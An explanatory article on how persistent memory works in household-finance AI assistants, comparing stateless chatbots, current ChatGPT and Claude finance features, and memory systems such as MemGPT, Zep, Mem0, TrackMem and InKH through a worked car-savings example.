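# Persistent memory in household-finance AI agents: what it adds to a stateless chatbot, and the risks of storing financial histories

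## What a chatbot forgets and what a household-finance agent stores

A household-finance agent is an AI assistant that answers questions about a family's money, such as where last month's pay went, which bills are due before the next payday, and whether the family can afford a car. It usually has read-only access to the family's bank accounts, so it can see balances and payments but can't move money. Some agents also keep a lasting record of things the family has mentioned, such as a savings goal, a rule about how much cash to hold back, or a debt to a relative that doesn't appear in any bank's records.

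An ordinary chatbot has no such record. Keeping one creates a new store of sensitive information on a company's servers, and people who build and study these systems disagree about how much it should contain. Some favour a record that the software updates as the family's life changes. Others would have the model go back to the original data for every question. A third group would store as little as possible, because a company cannot leak data it never stored. All three groups start from the fact that the language model inside a chatbot retains nothing about the person using it.

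### A model call has no past

A large language model is a set of numbers fixed by training, and answering questions doesn't change them. When an application such as ChatGPT sends the model some text, the model produces a reply, but nothing from the exchange is stored in the model. Engineers call this a stateless call.

Chat feels continuous because the application resends the conversation with every new message. Suppose a user types "We're saving for a car", gets a reply, and then types "How long will it take?" The application sends the model the first message, the first reply and the new question, so the model can connect "it" to the car. If the user asks the same question in a fresh conversation next week, the application sends only the question, and the model can't connect "it" to the car.

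A stateless chatbot carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so the user has to restate everything. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares chatbots without memory to "brilliant interns who forget everything once the meeting ends". Even within a conversation, the model has to be given the earlier messages again before each reply. ChatGPT users can still choose to chat without memory. The 27 August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes a temporary chat that by default uses no memories and creates none.

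The context window is the limit on how much text a model can read for one reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters each in ordinary English. The application's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or bank data must all fit within it. ChatGPT now turns a paste of more than 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens) into an attachment, partly, OpenAI says, because a large paste could otherwise use up the whole window.

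Bank data are usually longer than the text people paste into a chatbot. A household with 100 payments and transfers a month produces 2,400 lines in two years, or 60,000 tokens at a guess of 25 tokens a line. Many current models can process that much text at once, but a large enough context window may not remove the need for memory.

The context window holds information for only one reply. A model with room for two years of transactions can use all of them to answer tonight's question, but the application has to supply them again tomorrow. It can get the transactions from the bank, but not the sentence "we are saving for a car". Unless some software stored that sentence, the couple has to type it again, however large the window is. Even full-context reading, in which the application gives the model the whole history instead of selected memories, depends on someone having kept the history.

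### What persistent memory adds

Persistent memory is information about a user that an application stores outside the model and brings back into later conversations. During or after a conversation, the software saves details worth keeping, such as "goal: car, $15,000", to a database. When the user asks a question, often days or months later, the software selects stored items that seem relevant (this is called retrieval) and places them in the context window with the question. The model then replies as though the user had just mentioned the car.

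Each step can fail separately. The software may never store a fact, may store it but fail to retrieve it when it is needed, or may retrieve a fact that was true in March but is false in October. These failures can all look like the same bad answer to the user, but they need different fixes.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has two common forms of memory. According to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*, Claude extracts details such as the user's role and preferences after each chat and adds them to a running summary, rather than keeping whole conversations as its memory. A separate setting lets it search past chats. A summary is short enough to include in every conversation but leaves out detail, while a search can bring back the original wording if it finds the right chat. Business customers got this general memory in September 2025 and individual subscribers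 in October, according to Axios. Syracuse University says it was extended to all users, including those who don't pay, in March 2026.

Reading from memory and writing to it are separate permissions. OpenAI lets users start a "personalised" temporary chat, which draws on stored memories but adds none. Memory can also be restricted to a group of conversations. A ChatGPT project, which is a folder of related chats, can have project-only memory. ChatGPT then draws only on conversations in that project and doesn't use what it learns there in other chats. A description of a finance assistant's memory should therefore specify what the assistant stores, when it uses what it has stored, and in which conversations.

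For household finance, the most useful distinction is between account data and stated context. *Account data* are the balances, transactions and debts that banks and card companies supply. They normally reach the assistant through an account aggregator, a company such as Plaid that passes data from banks to apps with the customer's permission. *Stated context* is information that only the user can supply: goals, rules, informal debts and the reasons behind a decision.

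Account data update whenever the aggregator syncs, but stated context stays as the user typed it until someone changes it, even if the user's circumstances change. Some facts are stored in both places. For example, a couple may tell the assistant their take-home pay, which also appears in their bank data as a monthly deposit, and the two figures may later differ.

Account data have gaps too. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* warns that some institutions share balances but not the full transaction history, loan details, interest rates or due dates. Spending totals can also be wrong if the software counts transfers, card repayments or reimbursements as spending. For example, it may record a $500 transfer from checking to savings as an expense, although the user has spent nothing. OpenAI suggests that the user reclassify the transaction and ask ChatGPT to remember the correction, which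 itself relies on memory.

An agent may also store what its software infers, which is less certain. A transfer of the same amount to the same person on the first of each month is probably rent, but possibly a loan repayment or child support. The bank's data shows the transfer, but nobody has stated the reason for it. Era, a company that sells a finance service for use inside Claude and other assistants, seems to have designed the service to handle such inferences. Anthropic's *Era Context*, the service's entry in Claude's directory of add-ons, lists tools for checking balances and analysing spending, and a separate group under the heading "knowledge" that includes one tool to fetch the user's financial context, one to confirm or reject an inference, and one to forget.

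### One car, four answers

A hypothetical couple has saved $9,000 towards a $15,000 car. Their fixed costs are $3,700 a month, including repayments on an informal loan from one partner's parents. Their rule is to keep at least $2,000 in their checking account. Their combined take-home pay recently fell from $5,200 to $4,400 a month because one of them now works fewer hours. They ask, "When can we buy the car?"

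If everything left over after fixed costs goes towards the car, and one ignores interest and price changes, the sum is short:

months = (price − savings) ÷ (take-home pay − fixed costs), rounded up.

The first part is 15,000 − 9,000 = $6,000. The rest depends on what the assistant has to work with.

A stateless chatbot has none of these numbers. It can ask for them, or give general advice about setting a target and automating a monthly transfer. If a couple types in all the figures, it can do the calculation as well as any agent. But they must enter the figures every time and remember each relevant fact without prompting, and people tend to leave out facts like the checking rule.

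**An agent with account data only** can see the new pay of $4,400 arriving and the $3,700 going out, so it has the right surplus of $700 a month, but it can't tell which car they mean. Suppose they tell it the price, and their checking account holds exactly the $2,000 minimum. Nothing in the bank's data marks that money as off limits, so the agent may well add it to the savings for a total of $11,000, then divide the $4,000 still needed by $700 and get 5.7, or six months. If the couple bought the car then, they would have $200 left across both accounts.

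The parents' loan can add to the error, because bank records show a repayment as a transfer to a private person. If the repayment were $300 a month and the agent mistook it for optional spending, the apparent surplus would rise to $1,000 and the agent's answer would fall to four months.

**An agent that remembers the old pay** also correctly remembers the goal, the checking rule and the loan. It divides $6,000 by a surplus of $1,500, based on that pay, and answers "four months." At their real rate of saving, the couple would have $11,800 after four months and be $3,200 short. Even if they broke their own rule and emptied the checking account, they would still be $1,200 short. This is probably the most persuasive of the wrong answers, because an assistant that brings up the parents' loan without prompting seems well informed.

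From the day their pay fell until someone records the new figure, the $5,200 is a *stale value*, meaning that later events have made it wrong and nothing has replaced it. Once the record contains $4,400, the old figure becomes a *superseded value*. Software can, in principle, resolve a superseded value by taking the newer entry, but it has to detect a stale value from other evidence. Here that evidence is the smaller deposits in the linked account, which an agent with both a memory and a bank link could compare with the recorded pay. It would help if the record also held the pay figure's *provenance*, that is, where and when the agent learned it. An entry reading "$5,200, stated by the user in January" gives the agent more reason to check October's deposits than "$5,200" alone.

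An agent with a current record divides $6,000 by $700, gets 8.6, and answers that it will take about nine months. By then the couple would have $15,300 and would not have drawn on their checking account.

The 15% pay cut more than doubled the wait because the surplus is a small difference between income and spending, and losing $800 removed more than half of it. The less a household has left over, the more a small error in the stored record changes the estimate. At the new level of pay, an error of $100 a month in either direction moves the estimate to eight months or to ten.

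Even the nine-month estimate relies on an unstated assumption that the couple will still be repaying the loan when they have saved enough for the car. If they owe the parents only $900 more, at $300 a month, their surplus would rise to $1,000 after three months, and they could buy the car in seven months instead of nine. No bank has a record of that $900 balance, and the couple might not think to mention it unless the agent asked.

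The example favours memory because the answer depends on a goal and a private rule. An agent with only account data would answer "How much did we spend on groceries?" just as well as one with memory, since that question requires neither.

### What the products do, as of December 2026

Two large AI companies now offer bank connections inside their general assistants. OpenAI came first, with a preview that it described in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic followed six months later with Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). A week after that came a feature for spending money, which the company set out in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The companies' own pages give these dates, all of them in 2026:

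| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | ChatGPT finance preview opens to Pro subscribers in the US, on web and iOS | OpenAI |
| 25–26 June | Plus subscribers in the US gain access; Android support arrives for Plus and Pro | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| 21 September | Credit reports and scores from Experian, a credit bureau, for Plus and Pro | OpenAI |
| 2 October | US users on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan begin to gain access | OpenAI |
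| 5 November | Claude Personal Finance begins as a beta for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers in the US | Anthropic |
| 13 November | ChatGPT Wallet lets agents make purchases, for Pro subscribers in the US | OpenAI |

The possible audience is very large. At the May launch OpenAI reported that more than 200 million people a month were already coming to ChatGPT for budgeting, questions about their investments and financial planning. That counts people asking about money, and does not measure how many have since linked a bank account. By November ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users. Some of the people who do link accounts appear to be new to this sort of tool. Plaid's data, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, reports, point that way: of the Americans who had connected an AI assistant to their accounts by this route, almost two in three were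 newcomers to the personal finance apps that Plaid serves. (Plaid earns money from these connections and has every reason to publicise the figure.)

ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities from linked accounts, and it supports more than 12,000 institutions. Credit data come through a separate Experian connection and update monthly, so a card balance in the credit report can lag behind the balance at the bank. OpenAI says the finance feature cannot move money, pay bills, trade, change account settings or file taxes.

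ChatGPT also keeps what OpenAI calls financial memories, a dedicated store for what the user says about money. OpenAI's examples resemble what the couple above might say, such as that they are saving to buy a car early next year, still owe their parents money, or want to keep a certain amount in checking. ChatGPT can use these memories in later financial conversations, including ones that start outside the Finances page, and users can view and delete them. Users can also describe a property or private loan that no connected institution reports, and ChatGPT can save it in the same store. ChatGPT can therefore store every fact the fourth answer needs, but the stored pay figure may not be this month's.

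OpenAI's launch announcement shows what the bank link by itself changes by comparing two answers to the same request for a plan to save a bit more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gives generic advice to pick a target, cut back on takeout, cancel subscriptions, and move $75 a week automatically. With linked accounts, it tabulates the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May, proposes a cap for each category, and estimates savings of about $705 a month.

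The second answer is far more specific, but its savings do not follow from its own figures. Dining came to about $1,620 over those 14 weeks, or some $500 a month, so a $450 cap saves around $50, not the $200 listed in the plan. The plan also lists $200 in savings from capping shopping at $300, although spending was about $390 a month, and $150 from capping transportation at $400, although spending was about $450. Across all categories, the correct savings are roughly $240 to $350 a month, at best half the plan's total of $705. They may be slightly higher if recent spending was above average, but the answer shows only totals. It also includes no goal, minimum balance or debt outside the banks, so it reflects the agent that has only account data. Someone planning a car purchase around the $705 would miss the date even if the agent's memory worked correctly.

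**Claude Personal Finance** has access to less data. Anthropic lists the bank's name, each account's name, type and last four digits, balances, credit limits, and up to two years of transactions. Ehsan notes that it does not have access to investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms, so it can show where the money in a checking account went but cannot review a retirement portfolio or judge a mortgage rate. Free users and business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans do not have the feature. Access is also read-only.

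Anthropic's example of the product in use needs no stored goals. Ten days before payday, a user asks where the month's money went. Claude adds up $4,309.37 of spending, including $1,024.51 on food and drink. When the user asks what is left, Claude finds four payments still to come out of checking and reports that $1,393.22 is left. Both answers use only account data and the conversation. Our couple would get a good answer about their groceries this way, but for the car they would have to tell Claude the price, the rule and the loan.

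Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* says that, according to Anthropic, Claude is designed not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used someone's accounts, and not to search that chat later. This is the most direct statement on the point, but it is a competitor's paraphrase, and Era has a motive to stress the limitation because it sells a shared memory that fills this gap. The claim is still likely to be right, since Era attributes it to Anthropic and users could easily check it.

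If this is right, Anthropic has kept Claude's memory separate from users' bank data, while OpenAI has joined the two. Claude's general memory still works in ordinary chats, so if a couple mention the car in a chat with no accounts involved, it may well appear in Claude's running summary. Anything they say in a chat that has touched their bank data would not carry over to other chats. This is a deliberate choice to store little, and it means the couple would have to repeat themselves.

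Smaller companies are building on top of these assistants. Era connects banks in more than 40 countries, whereas Claude's own feature links up to 16 banks, all in the US. Era also advertises that a goal the user states in Claude will appear in ChatGPT. Rocket Money, an app that tracks spending, cancels subscriptions and negotiates bills, has built an assistant called Rowan on Claude. Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code* presents Rowan as Rocket Money's newest product. Users text Rowan, and because a text thread has no obvious point where a new conversation begins, they will probably expect more continuity from it than from a chat window with a "new chat" button.

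Keverenge (2026) mentions in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through its link with Google Wallet. According to the same article, Bank of America has warned its customers not to give their banking passwords to AI assistants. Connections through Plaid avoid that problem because the user signs in to the bank directly and the assistant never receives the password.

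ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents make payments as well as give advice. It works with dots, OpenAI's name for always-on agents that continue a task between conversations. The dot pays with a substitute credential and never has the real card number. OpenAI developed the system with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that, for now, the user reviews the items, learns the total, picks the card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their sites.

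Wallet is separate from the finance feature, which still cannot move money, but it means that a wrong memory can lead to a bad purchase. If a dot based the couple's budget on a stored pay figure of $5,200, it might propose a purchase they could no longer afford. The approval screen would show the correct items, total and card, so the couple would have to spot the problem themselves.

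## The case for a maintained record, and how one is built

A stored pay figure can go out of date, so people who build memory systems have software enter each new fact, check it against the existing entries, and close the ones that no longer hold. If that works, the couple saving for a car can get the nine-month answer whenever they ask, without retyping the price, the checking rule or the loan.

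### What the record is for

The most obvious benefit is that users stop repeating themselves. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, and later gets a suggestion of chicken for dinner from an assistant without memory. Household finance involves many more such facts. In Anthropic's interview about the Rowan assistant, Chase Adams, who runs AI engineering at Rocket Money, gave the example of a month with three birthdays, when the budget should flex. Adams said people do such sums in their heads and do them badly. *Absorbing Complexity* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem "financial cognition friction", meaning the effort of restating scattered information, old judgements and risk preferences to a system that discards them after each answer.

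With a memory, an agent can also apply a rule that the question doesn't mention. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an investor named Kenji, who says that he won't lose more than 0.3% on any holding before selling. Five sessions later, he mentions buying Sony shares at ¥13,420. An agent needs both remarks to work out that he would sell the shares at about ¥13,380, but a search for text resembling the question finds only the purchase, because the rule doesn't mention Sony. The couple's checking rule has the same problem. "When can we buy the car?" doesn't resemble "we keep at least $2,000 in checking", but the rule changes the answer from six months to nine.

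A maintained record should also keep the reasons behind decisions. Another test question from Cheung and colleagues is what first made an investor raise his price target for Exxon Mobil above $126. He didn't explain the new target when he announced it, but in the session before, he had said that oil at $94 was making him reconsider. Suppose the couple decided in spring not to repay the parents' loan early, because one partner's job looked insecure and they wanted cash on hand. An agent that kept the reason can suggest revisiting the decision once the job is safe, while one that kept only "don't prepay the loan" would go on repeating it.

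The builders don't think larger context windows remove the need for a maintained record. Chhikara and colleagues argue that larger windows only delay the problem, because years of conversation will outgrow any window and a fact the user mentioned once gets buried among thousands of tokens on other subjects. Adams prefers small contexts even when large ones are available, and would rather make five short calls to a model than a single very long one.

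There is decent evidence that models can use a good record. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models exactly the stored entries that each question required, and the models answered 79% to 96% of the questions correctly. The same models did much worse with records they had built themselves, so the difficult part is building the record.

### From a remark to an answer

Most of these systems follow the same steps but differ in how much they leave to a language model. Suppose one partner writes in October, "My hours got cut in August, so we're down to $4,400 a month."

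1. Extraction. A language model reads the message and picks out facts worth keeping, such as "combined take-home pay is $4,400 a month". It usually reads a few earlier messages too, since "$4,400 a month" by itself could be pay, rent or spending.
2. Matching. The software looks for existing entries on the same subject and finds "take-home pay: $5,200". It typically does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that entries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
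3. Updating. A model or a fixed rule determines whether the new fact adds to the old one or replaces it. The software can then overwrite the $5,200, delete it, or keep it with an end date.
4. Provenance. The software records who stated the fact, when, and in which message.
5. Retrieval and answering. When the couple next ask about the car, the model gets the relevant entries along with the question.

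Mistakes in the early steps last longer. If the extraction step misreads the pay figure, the error stays in the record and affects every later answer that uses it until it is corrected, whereas a bad retrieval affects only one answer.

### MemGPT, Zep and Mem0

Agent memory is a young field. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on it from 2023 to 2025, with output rising fastest in 2025. Three systems from this period introduced most of the techniques that finance agents now use.

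*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) addresses the small context windows of the models then available. GPT-4 at its release could read about 8,000 tokens at once, or some 140 short messages by the paper's estimate. The two years of household transactions from the earlier example would have filled that window more than seven times. *MemGPT* borrows its solution from operating systems. A computer keeps the data it is using in fast main memory, leaves the rest on disk, and moves pieces between the two as programs need them. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and outside databases as the disk.

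MemGPT has the model maintain its own memory. The model calls functions to edit key facts about the user, which are kept in part of the context window. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the software replaces a batch of messages with a running summary and keeps the originals in a searchable database. Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32% correctly with only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full text. MemGPT later became a platform named Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

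The weak point is that the model has to decide when to search. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that never looks for a critical fact because it has no indication that the fact is stored. An agent that has stored the checking rule has no obvious reason to look for it when someone asks about a car.

Zep, a commercial service, builds the record outside the conversation (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025). It stores facts as a graph, in which people, accounts and other things are points and the facts are lines connecting them. It also keeps every original message and links each fact to its source, so a doubtful entry can be traced.

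Zep's main contribution is its handling of time. Each fact has four timestamps. Two mark when the fact started and stopped being true, and two mark when the system started and stopped treating it as current. From the partner's October message, Zep could infer that the new pay began in August. It would then end the $5,200 entry in August and record October as the date it received the news. So it could answer "What was our pay in September?" correctly with $4,400. It could also show that the record still contained $5,200 that month, which would explain why the agent had then told the couple they could have a car in four months. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates the same feature with a user who has moved house since February and asks about the old address.

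Zep searches by meaning, by keyword and by following lines in the graph, and it gives the model each fact along with its dates. But a fact remains current until a newer one displaces it, so between August and October Zep would have presented the $5,200 as the couple's current pay. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) criticises Zep for having no forgetting mechanism and for storing scheduling details in the same form as lasting traits. Cheung and colleagues also point out that Zep closes an old fact only when a language model flags two sentences as conflicting, so if the model misses the conflict, both figures stay open.

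Mem0, also a commercial product, began with a simpler design. In the 2025 version, the software compares each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones, and a language model picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an entry, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. Chhikara and colleagues presented this design as giving up some accuracy for much faster replies. On a set of conversations averaging 26,000 tokens, Mem0 answered 67% of questions correctly, while a model that read the whole conversation answered 73% correctly. Mem0 returned 95% of its replies within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the model that read everything.

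A year later, in April 2026, Mem0 stopped updating and deleting stored facts, and its software now only adds new ones. *The token efficient memory algorithm* explains that overwriting sometimes erased important details of the original fact, and that deleting sometimes removed information that would have mattered later. The new version would keep both the $5,200 and the $4,400, and retrieval would have to determine which is current. Mem0 reports that its score on LoCoMo, a widely used test of conversational memory, rose from 71.4 to 92.5 with this version. But the company changed retrieval in the same release, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping old facts.

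### TrackMem: different kinds of fact, different updates

A financial memory should overwrite some facts but keep others. When the couple raise their savings target, the new target replaces the old one, but last month's account balance is still true of last month. TrackMem, which Cheung and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to build this distinction into a financial memory. It outperformed the other memory systems they tested on FinLoCoMo, a benchmark they created. Several of them work at FinCatch, whose investment assistant has used TrackMem since July.

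TrackMem divides the record into four types of entry: views, anchors, attributes and claims. Anchors hold figures, which TrackMem treats differently depending on whether they are commitments or observations. TrackMem's categories are for investors, so the household examples below are adaptations.

| Entry | What it holds | Effect of a new statement | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | The user's opinion of one thing from one angle | Replaces the text; the old text goes into a history | "The car would make commuting easier" |
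| Anchor, commitment | A figure the user has decided on | Replaces the value; the old value goes into a history | Car budget: $15,000 |
| Anchor, observation | A figure that was true on a date | Joins the earlier figures | Savings in October: $9,000 |
| Attribute | A lasting trait or rule of the user | Rewrites the text; the old text goes into a history | Keep at least $2,000 in checking |
| Claim | One statement from one message | Joins the earlier claims, which never change | "We put off the holiday to save for the car" |

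The record stores views on different aspects of a subject as separate entries, so that one opinion doesn't replace another. An investor can think a company is growing well and that its shares are too expensive. Similarly, the couple could be sure they need a car but doubt that they can afford this one.

Whenever a user's view, attribute or commitment changes, TrackMem keeps the earlier state with a validity interval, which runs from the conversation where the user first stated it to the one where they changed it. The interval uses the dates of the conversations rather than the dates the software processed them, which matters if someone imports two years of old chats in one afternoon.

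Even so, the most recently mentioned number isn't always the current one. In one FinLoCoMo conversation, an investor named Sarah uses a discount rate of 8%, raises it to 8.25%, and then says she would add another quarter point if bond yields reached 4.3%. Her current rate is still 8.25%. Households often talk this way too ("if I get the promotion we'll be on $6,000"), and a memory that always keeps the latest figure would record $6,000 as their current income.

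To handle such cases, TrackMem stores a short description of what each number measures. When a new commitment arrives, the software gathers stored figures with the same subject, kind and unit, and uses a model to check whether the new figure revises any of them. Cheung and colleagues instruct the model to treat planned and actual amounts as different quantities, to do the same for a part and its whole, and to answer "different" when in doubt. They reason that keeping a duplicate is less harmful than losing a valid figure to a wrong merger.

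#### The pay cut

Take-home pay doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. TrackMem has figure types for price targets and completed trades, but none for salaries or bills. By its test, pay would count as an observation because the couple didn't decide it. The record would then show $5,200 in January and $4,400 in October as two equally valid readings, but a plan for the car needs one current figure, as a commitment would provide. A household version should probably let new income replace old income, regardless of who decided it, and keep monthly bank deposits as observations.

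With that change, the January entry reads "combined monthly take-home pay, $5,200, stated by the user". In October the partner reports $4,400. The software finds the January figure, the model classifies both as the same quantity, and $4,400 becomes the current value. The $5,200 moves into the history, dated January to October. That end date is two months late, because the hours fell in August and TrackMem uses the date of the conversation. The error doesn't affect the car calculation, but anyone who asks what the couple earned in September should get the answer from the bank data.

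Suppose instead that the partner had written, "I'm down to $1,600 a month." That is one person's pay, so the model should treat it as a different quantity from the combined figure, which would stay at $5,200. The agent would have the pay cut on record and still give the couple an estimate of four months. Wrongly separating two figures also does more harm here than a duplicate usually does. If the model doesn't treat $4,400 as a revision of $5,200, the record will contain two current incomes, and the estimate will depend on which one the agent happens to use.

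#### The checking rule

Cheung and colleagues have the extraction model sort a user's rules by what they cover. A rule about one company, such as "I cap NVDA at 7%," becomes a figure attached to Nvidia. A rule about everything the user owns, such as "I keep 10% in cash," becomes a constraint, which is a kind of attribute. The couple's $2,000 minimum resembles the cash rule, so it belongs with the constraints.

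The classification matters because it determines how TrackMem retrieves each item. When a question arrives, a single model call identifies the subjects and topics it concerns. The software then ranks views and claims by how closely they resemble the question, but it fetches all attributes every time by exact lookup, however the question is worded. The model therefore receives the checking rule and the savings goal, which are both attributes, along with the car question. It can then leave the $2,000 alone and answer nine months. If the extraction step had instead attached the $2,000 to the checking account as a figure, a question about a car might not have retrieved it. Income could be missed in the same way, so a household version would have to retrieve it for every question about what the family can afford, even when the user mentions only the car.

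TrackMem also gives the model some of the original messages, so the model can check a summary against what the user wrote. For a typical FinLoCoMo question, it includes about 27 messages, and everything it passes on totals around 2,600 tokens.

Attributes have their own weakness, because details can be lost when a model rewrites them. TrackMem keeps at most one entry of each kind, so all of a user's constraints share a text of up to 600 characters, which the model rewrites whenever a conversation touches on it. If a family has a checking minimum, a ban on store credit and a limit on birthday spending, every rewrite must preserve all three. The process is sensitive to small changes. When Cheung and colleagues reran the same conversations with slightly more randomness in the rewriting model, accuracy for one speaker fell from 71% to 60%.

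### Four failures in production

By October 2026 the FinCatch assistant had taken in 13,781 messages and held about 600 entries per user. Writing a batch of messages to memory cost around half a cent, and the median delay before a message reached the record was 19 minutes. A couple who reported a pay cut and opened a new chat ten minutes later could still get an answer based on the old pay. Cheung and colleagues describe four faults they found only after launch. They don't give a count for any of them, but each has an obvious equivalent in household finance.

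The assistant's own figures ended up in the record as the user's commitments. For example, an agent might tell the couple they could put $600 a month towards the car, and they might reply, "Interesting." A month later, it builds a plan as if they had committed to the $600. TrackMem now stores a figure as the user's only if the user stated it or clearly adopted it. The extraction instructions make similar distinctions for opinions. Asking whether Apple shares are a good buy doesn't count as liking them, but turning down a suggestion to buy cryptocurrency does count as a view, which helps predict the response to the next such suggestion. Mem0's current version, by contrast, gives facts that the agent generates "equal weight" with the user's, according to its documentation. That may suit an agent that needs to remember what it has booked or promised, but in a financial record it makes the label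 showing who supplied each number essential.

Users also wrote the same number in different forms. One might give a limit as 0.08 and later as 8%, which the software treated as a hundredfold increase. TrackMem now converts values to one scale for each unit. In family finances, amounts can also cover different periods. Pay of $4,400 a month is the same as $52,800 a year, and an agent that confuses the two periods will be wrong by a factor of twelve.

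The software had copied portfolio-wide limits onto each company under discussion, so when a user changed a limit, the change reached only some of the copies. If a family raised its checking minimum to $3,000 while talking about the car, a copy attached to the holiday plan would have stayed at $2,000. TrackMem now stores such a rule once, under the user. This doesn't settle which rule applies when two partners share a checking account and disagree about the minimum, because TrackMem keeps a separate record for each person.

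The extraction step used to treat uploaded files, drafts and the assistant itself as investments. A household agent with the same flaw could wrongly record a scanned payslip as something the family has opinions about. The new instructions limit investments to subjects the user could still hold a view on a year later, in an unrelated conversation. A company or a car passes that test, but a scanned payslip doesn't.

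### InKH: letting old facts fade

TrackMem acts on what users say, so it doesn't help during August and September, when the pay has fallen and nobody has mentioned it. The interaction-native knowledge harness (InKH), which Borjigin and colleagues proposed in June 2026, has two ways of dealing with such a stale value. The researchers, who work at the trading firm True Trading and at a company named Inc4.net, designed InKH for tasks like preparing trades and deciding whether to copy another trader, but the ideas carry over to household records fairly easily.

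One of them is decay. Each entry starts with a confidence, and the confidence falls as time passes without fresh confirmation:

effective confidence = c × e^(−rt) × e^(−γd)

c is the starting confidence, t is the time since something last confirmed the entry, and r is a rate that depends on the kind of fact. The second exponential accounts for changed circumstances. In it, d measures how far conditions have moved since the system learned the fact, and γ sets how much that change counts. The conditions are the state of the market for an investor, and might be a new job or a new baby for a family.

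Borjigin and colleagues give no rates for household facts, so this example uses plausible ones and ignores changed circumstances. Confidence in a pay figure starts at 0.95 and halves every six months. After nine months it is 0.34, low enough to justify asking "Are you still taking home $5,200?" Confidence in the checking rule also starts at 0.95 but halves only every five years, so it is still 0.86. If the rate is too fast, the agent keeps asking someone whose salary hasn't changed in a decade to confirm it, unless each payday's deposit counts as a confirmation and resets the decay.

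Mem0 uses "decay" to mean a change in ranking. Mem0 says its current software moves recently used memories up the ranking and idle ones down, without ever deleting any. A wrong pay figure that came up in every conversation would therefore move up, whereas InKH would keep lowering its confidence in the figure until evidence confirmed it.

InKH's other method is invalidation. When a new item arrives, the software scores how strongly it contradicts existing entries. If the score passes a threshold, the software immediately marks the old entry as invalid and reduces its effective confidence to zero. The new item can come from the user or from an observation by one of InKH's tools. In a household version, August's smaller deposit could reveal the pay cut two months before the couple mentioned it. But one small deposit might only reflect a week of unpaid leave, and the paper defines the contradiction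 score abstractly, without explaining how to calculate it.

InKH's software also selects relevant valid entries before each step and inserts them into the context, so the model doesn't have to search for them. In the experiments, these entries took up at most 600 tokens. This directly addresses a problem with MemGPT, where the model can miss stored information because it doesn't search for it, but it works only if the software selects the right entries.

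#### When a memory is good enough to act on

Borjigin and colleagues also limit what an agent may do with a memory. Each memory has a maturity level, which rises as the agent reuses the memory successfully, finds evidence for it, or has a person review it. Riskier actions require a higher level, a requirement they justify with a short calculation.

Let p be the probability that the entry is correct. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is correct and a loss L if it is wrong, and a multiplier λ gives extra weight to losses from risky actions. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain at least covers the expected loss:

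pB − (1 − p)λL ≥ 0

Moving every term with p to one side gives p(B + λL) ≥ λL, and therefore:

p ≥ λL / (B + λL)

Suppose an extra card payment would save the couple $40 in interest, but would leave them short and cost $200 in fees if the stored pay figure is wrong. With λ = 1, the agent should recommend the payment only if p is at least 200/240, or 0.83. A family with no savings might weigh the loss three times as heavily (λ = 3), which raises the threshold to 600/640, or 0.94. A pay figure that is 90% likely to be right would therefore justify the payment only at the lower threshold.

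This compares acting with doing nothing, but a household agent can usually ask the user. If a question settles the matter but takes time and causes annoyance that the user values at c, asking is worth pB − c. Acting without asking is better only when (1 − p)λL is no more than c, so p must be at least 1 − c/(λL). If the nuisance of a question is valued at $1, that threshold is 0.995, even with λ = 1. The agent should therefore ask before most decisions that depend on one remembered figure. Using the formula also requires a reliable value of p, and the paper reports no measurements of how often entries at each maturity level are correct.

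#### The benchmark results

InKH did very well in simulation. Borjigin and colleagues compared six designs on 7,680 simulated tasks each. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and lower stale use is better.

| Design | Quality | Stale use | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InKH | 0.815 | 0.009 | 0.90 s |
| InKH without invalidation | 0.765 | 0.271 | 0.96 s |
| Model searches its own wiki | 0.707 | 0.271 | 5.28 s |
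| Simple memory | 0.657 | 0.233 | 1.93 s |
| Tools but no memory | 0.540 | 0 | 1.35 s |
| Model alone | 0.440 | 0 | 0.65 s |

Both versions of InKH stored the same amount of information, and the full version marked about three of its 14 entries as invalid. Taken at face value, the results mean that removing false entries matters more than adding new ones.

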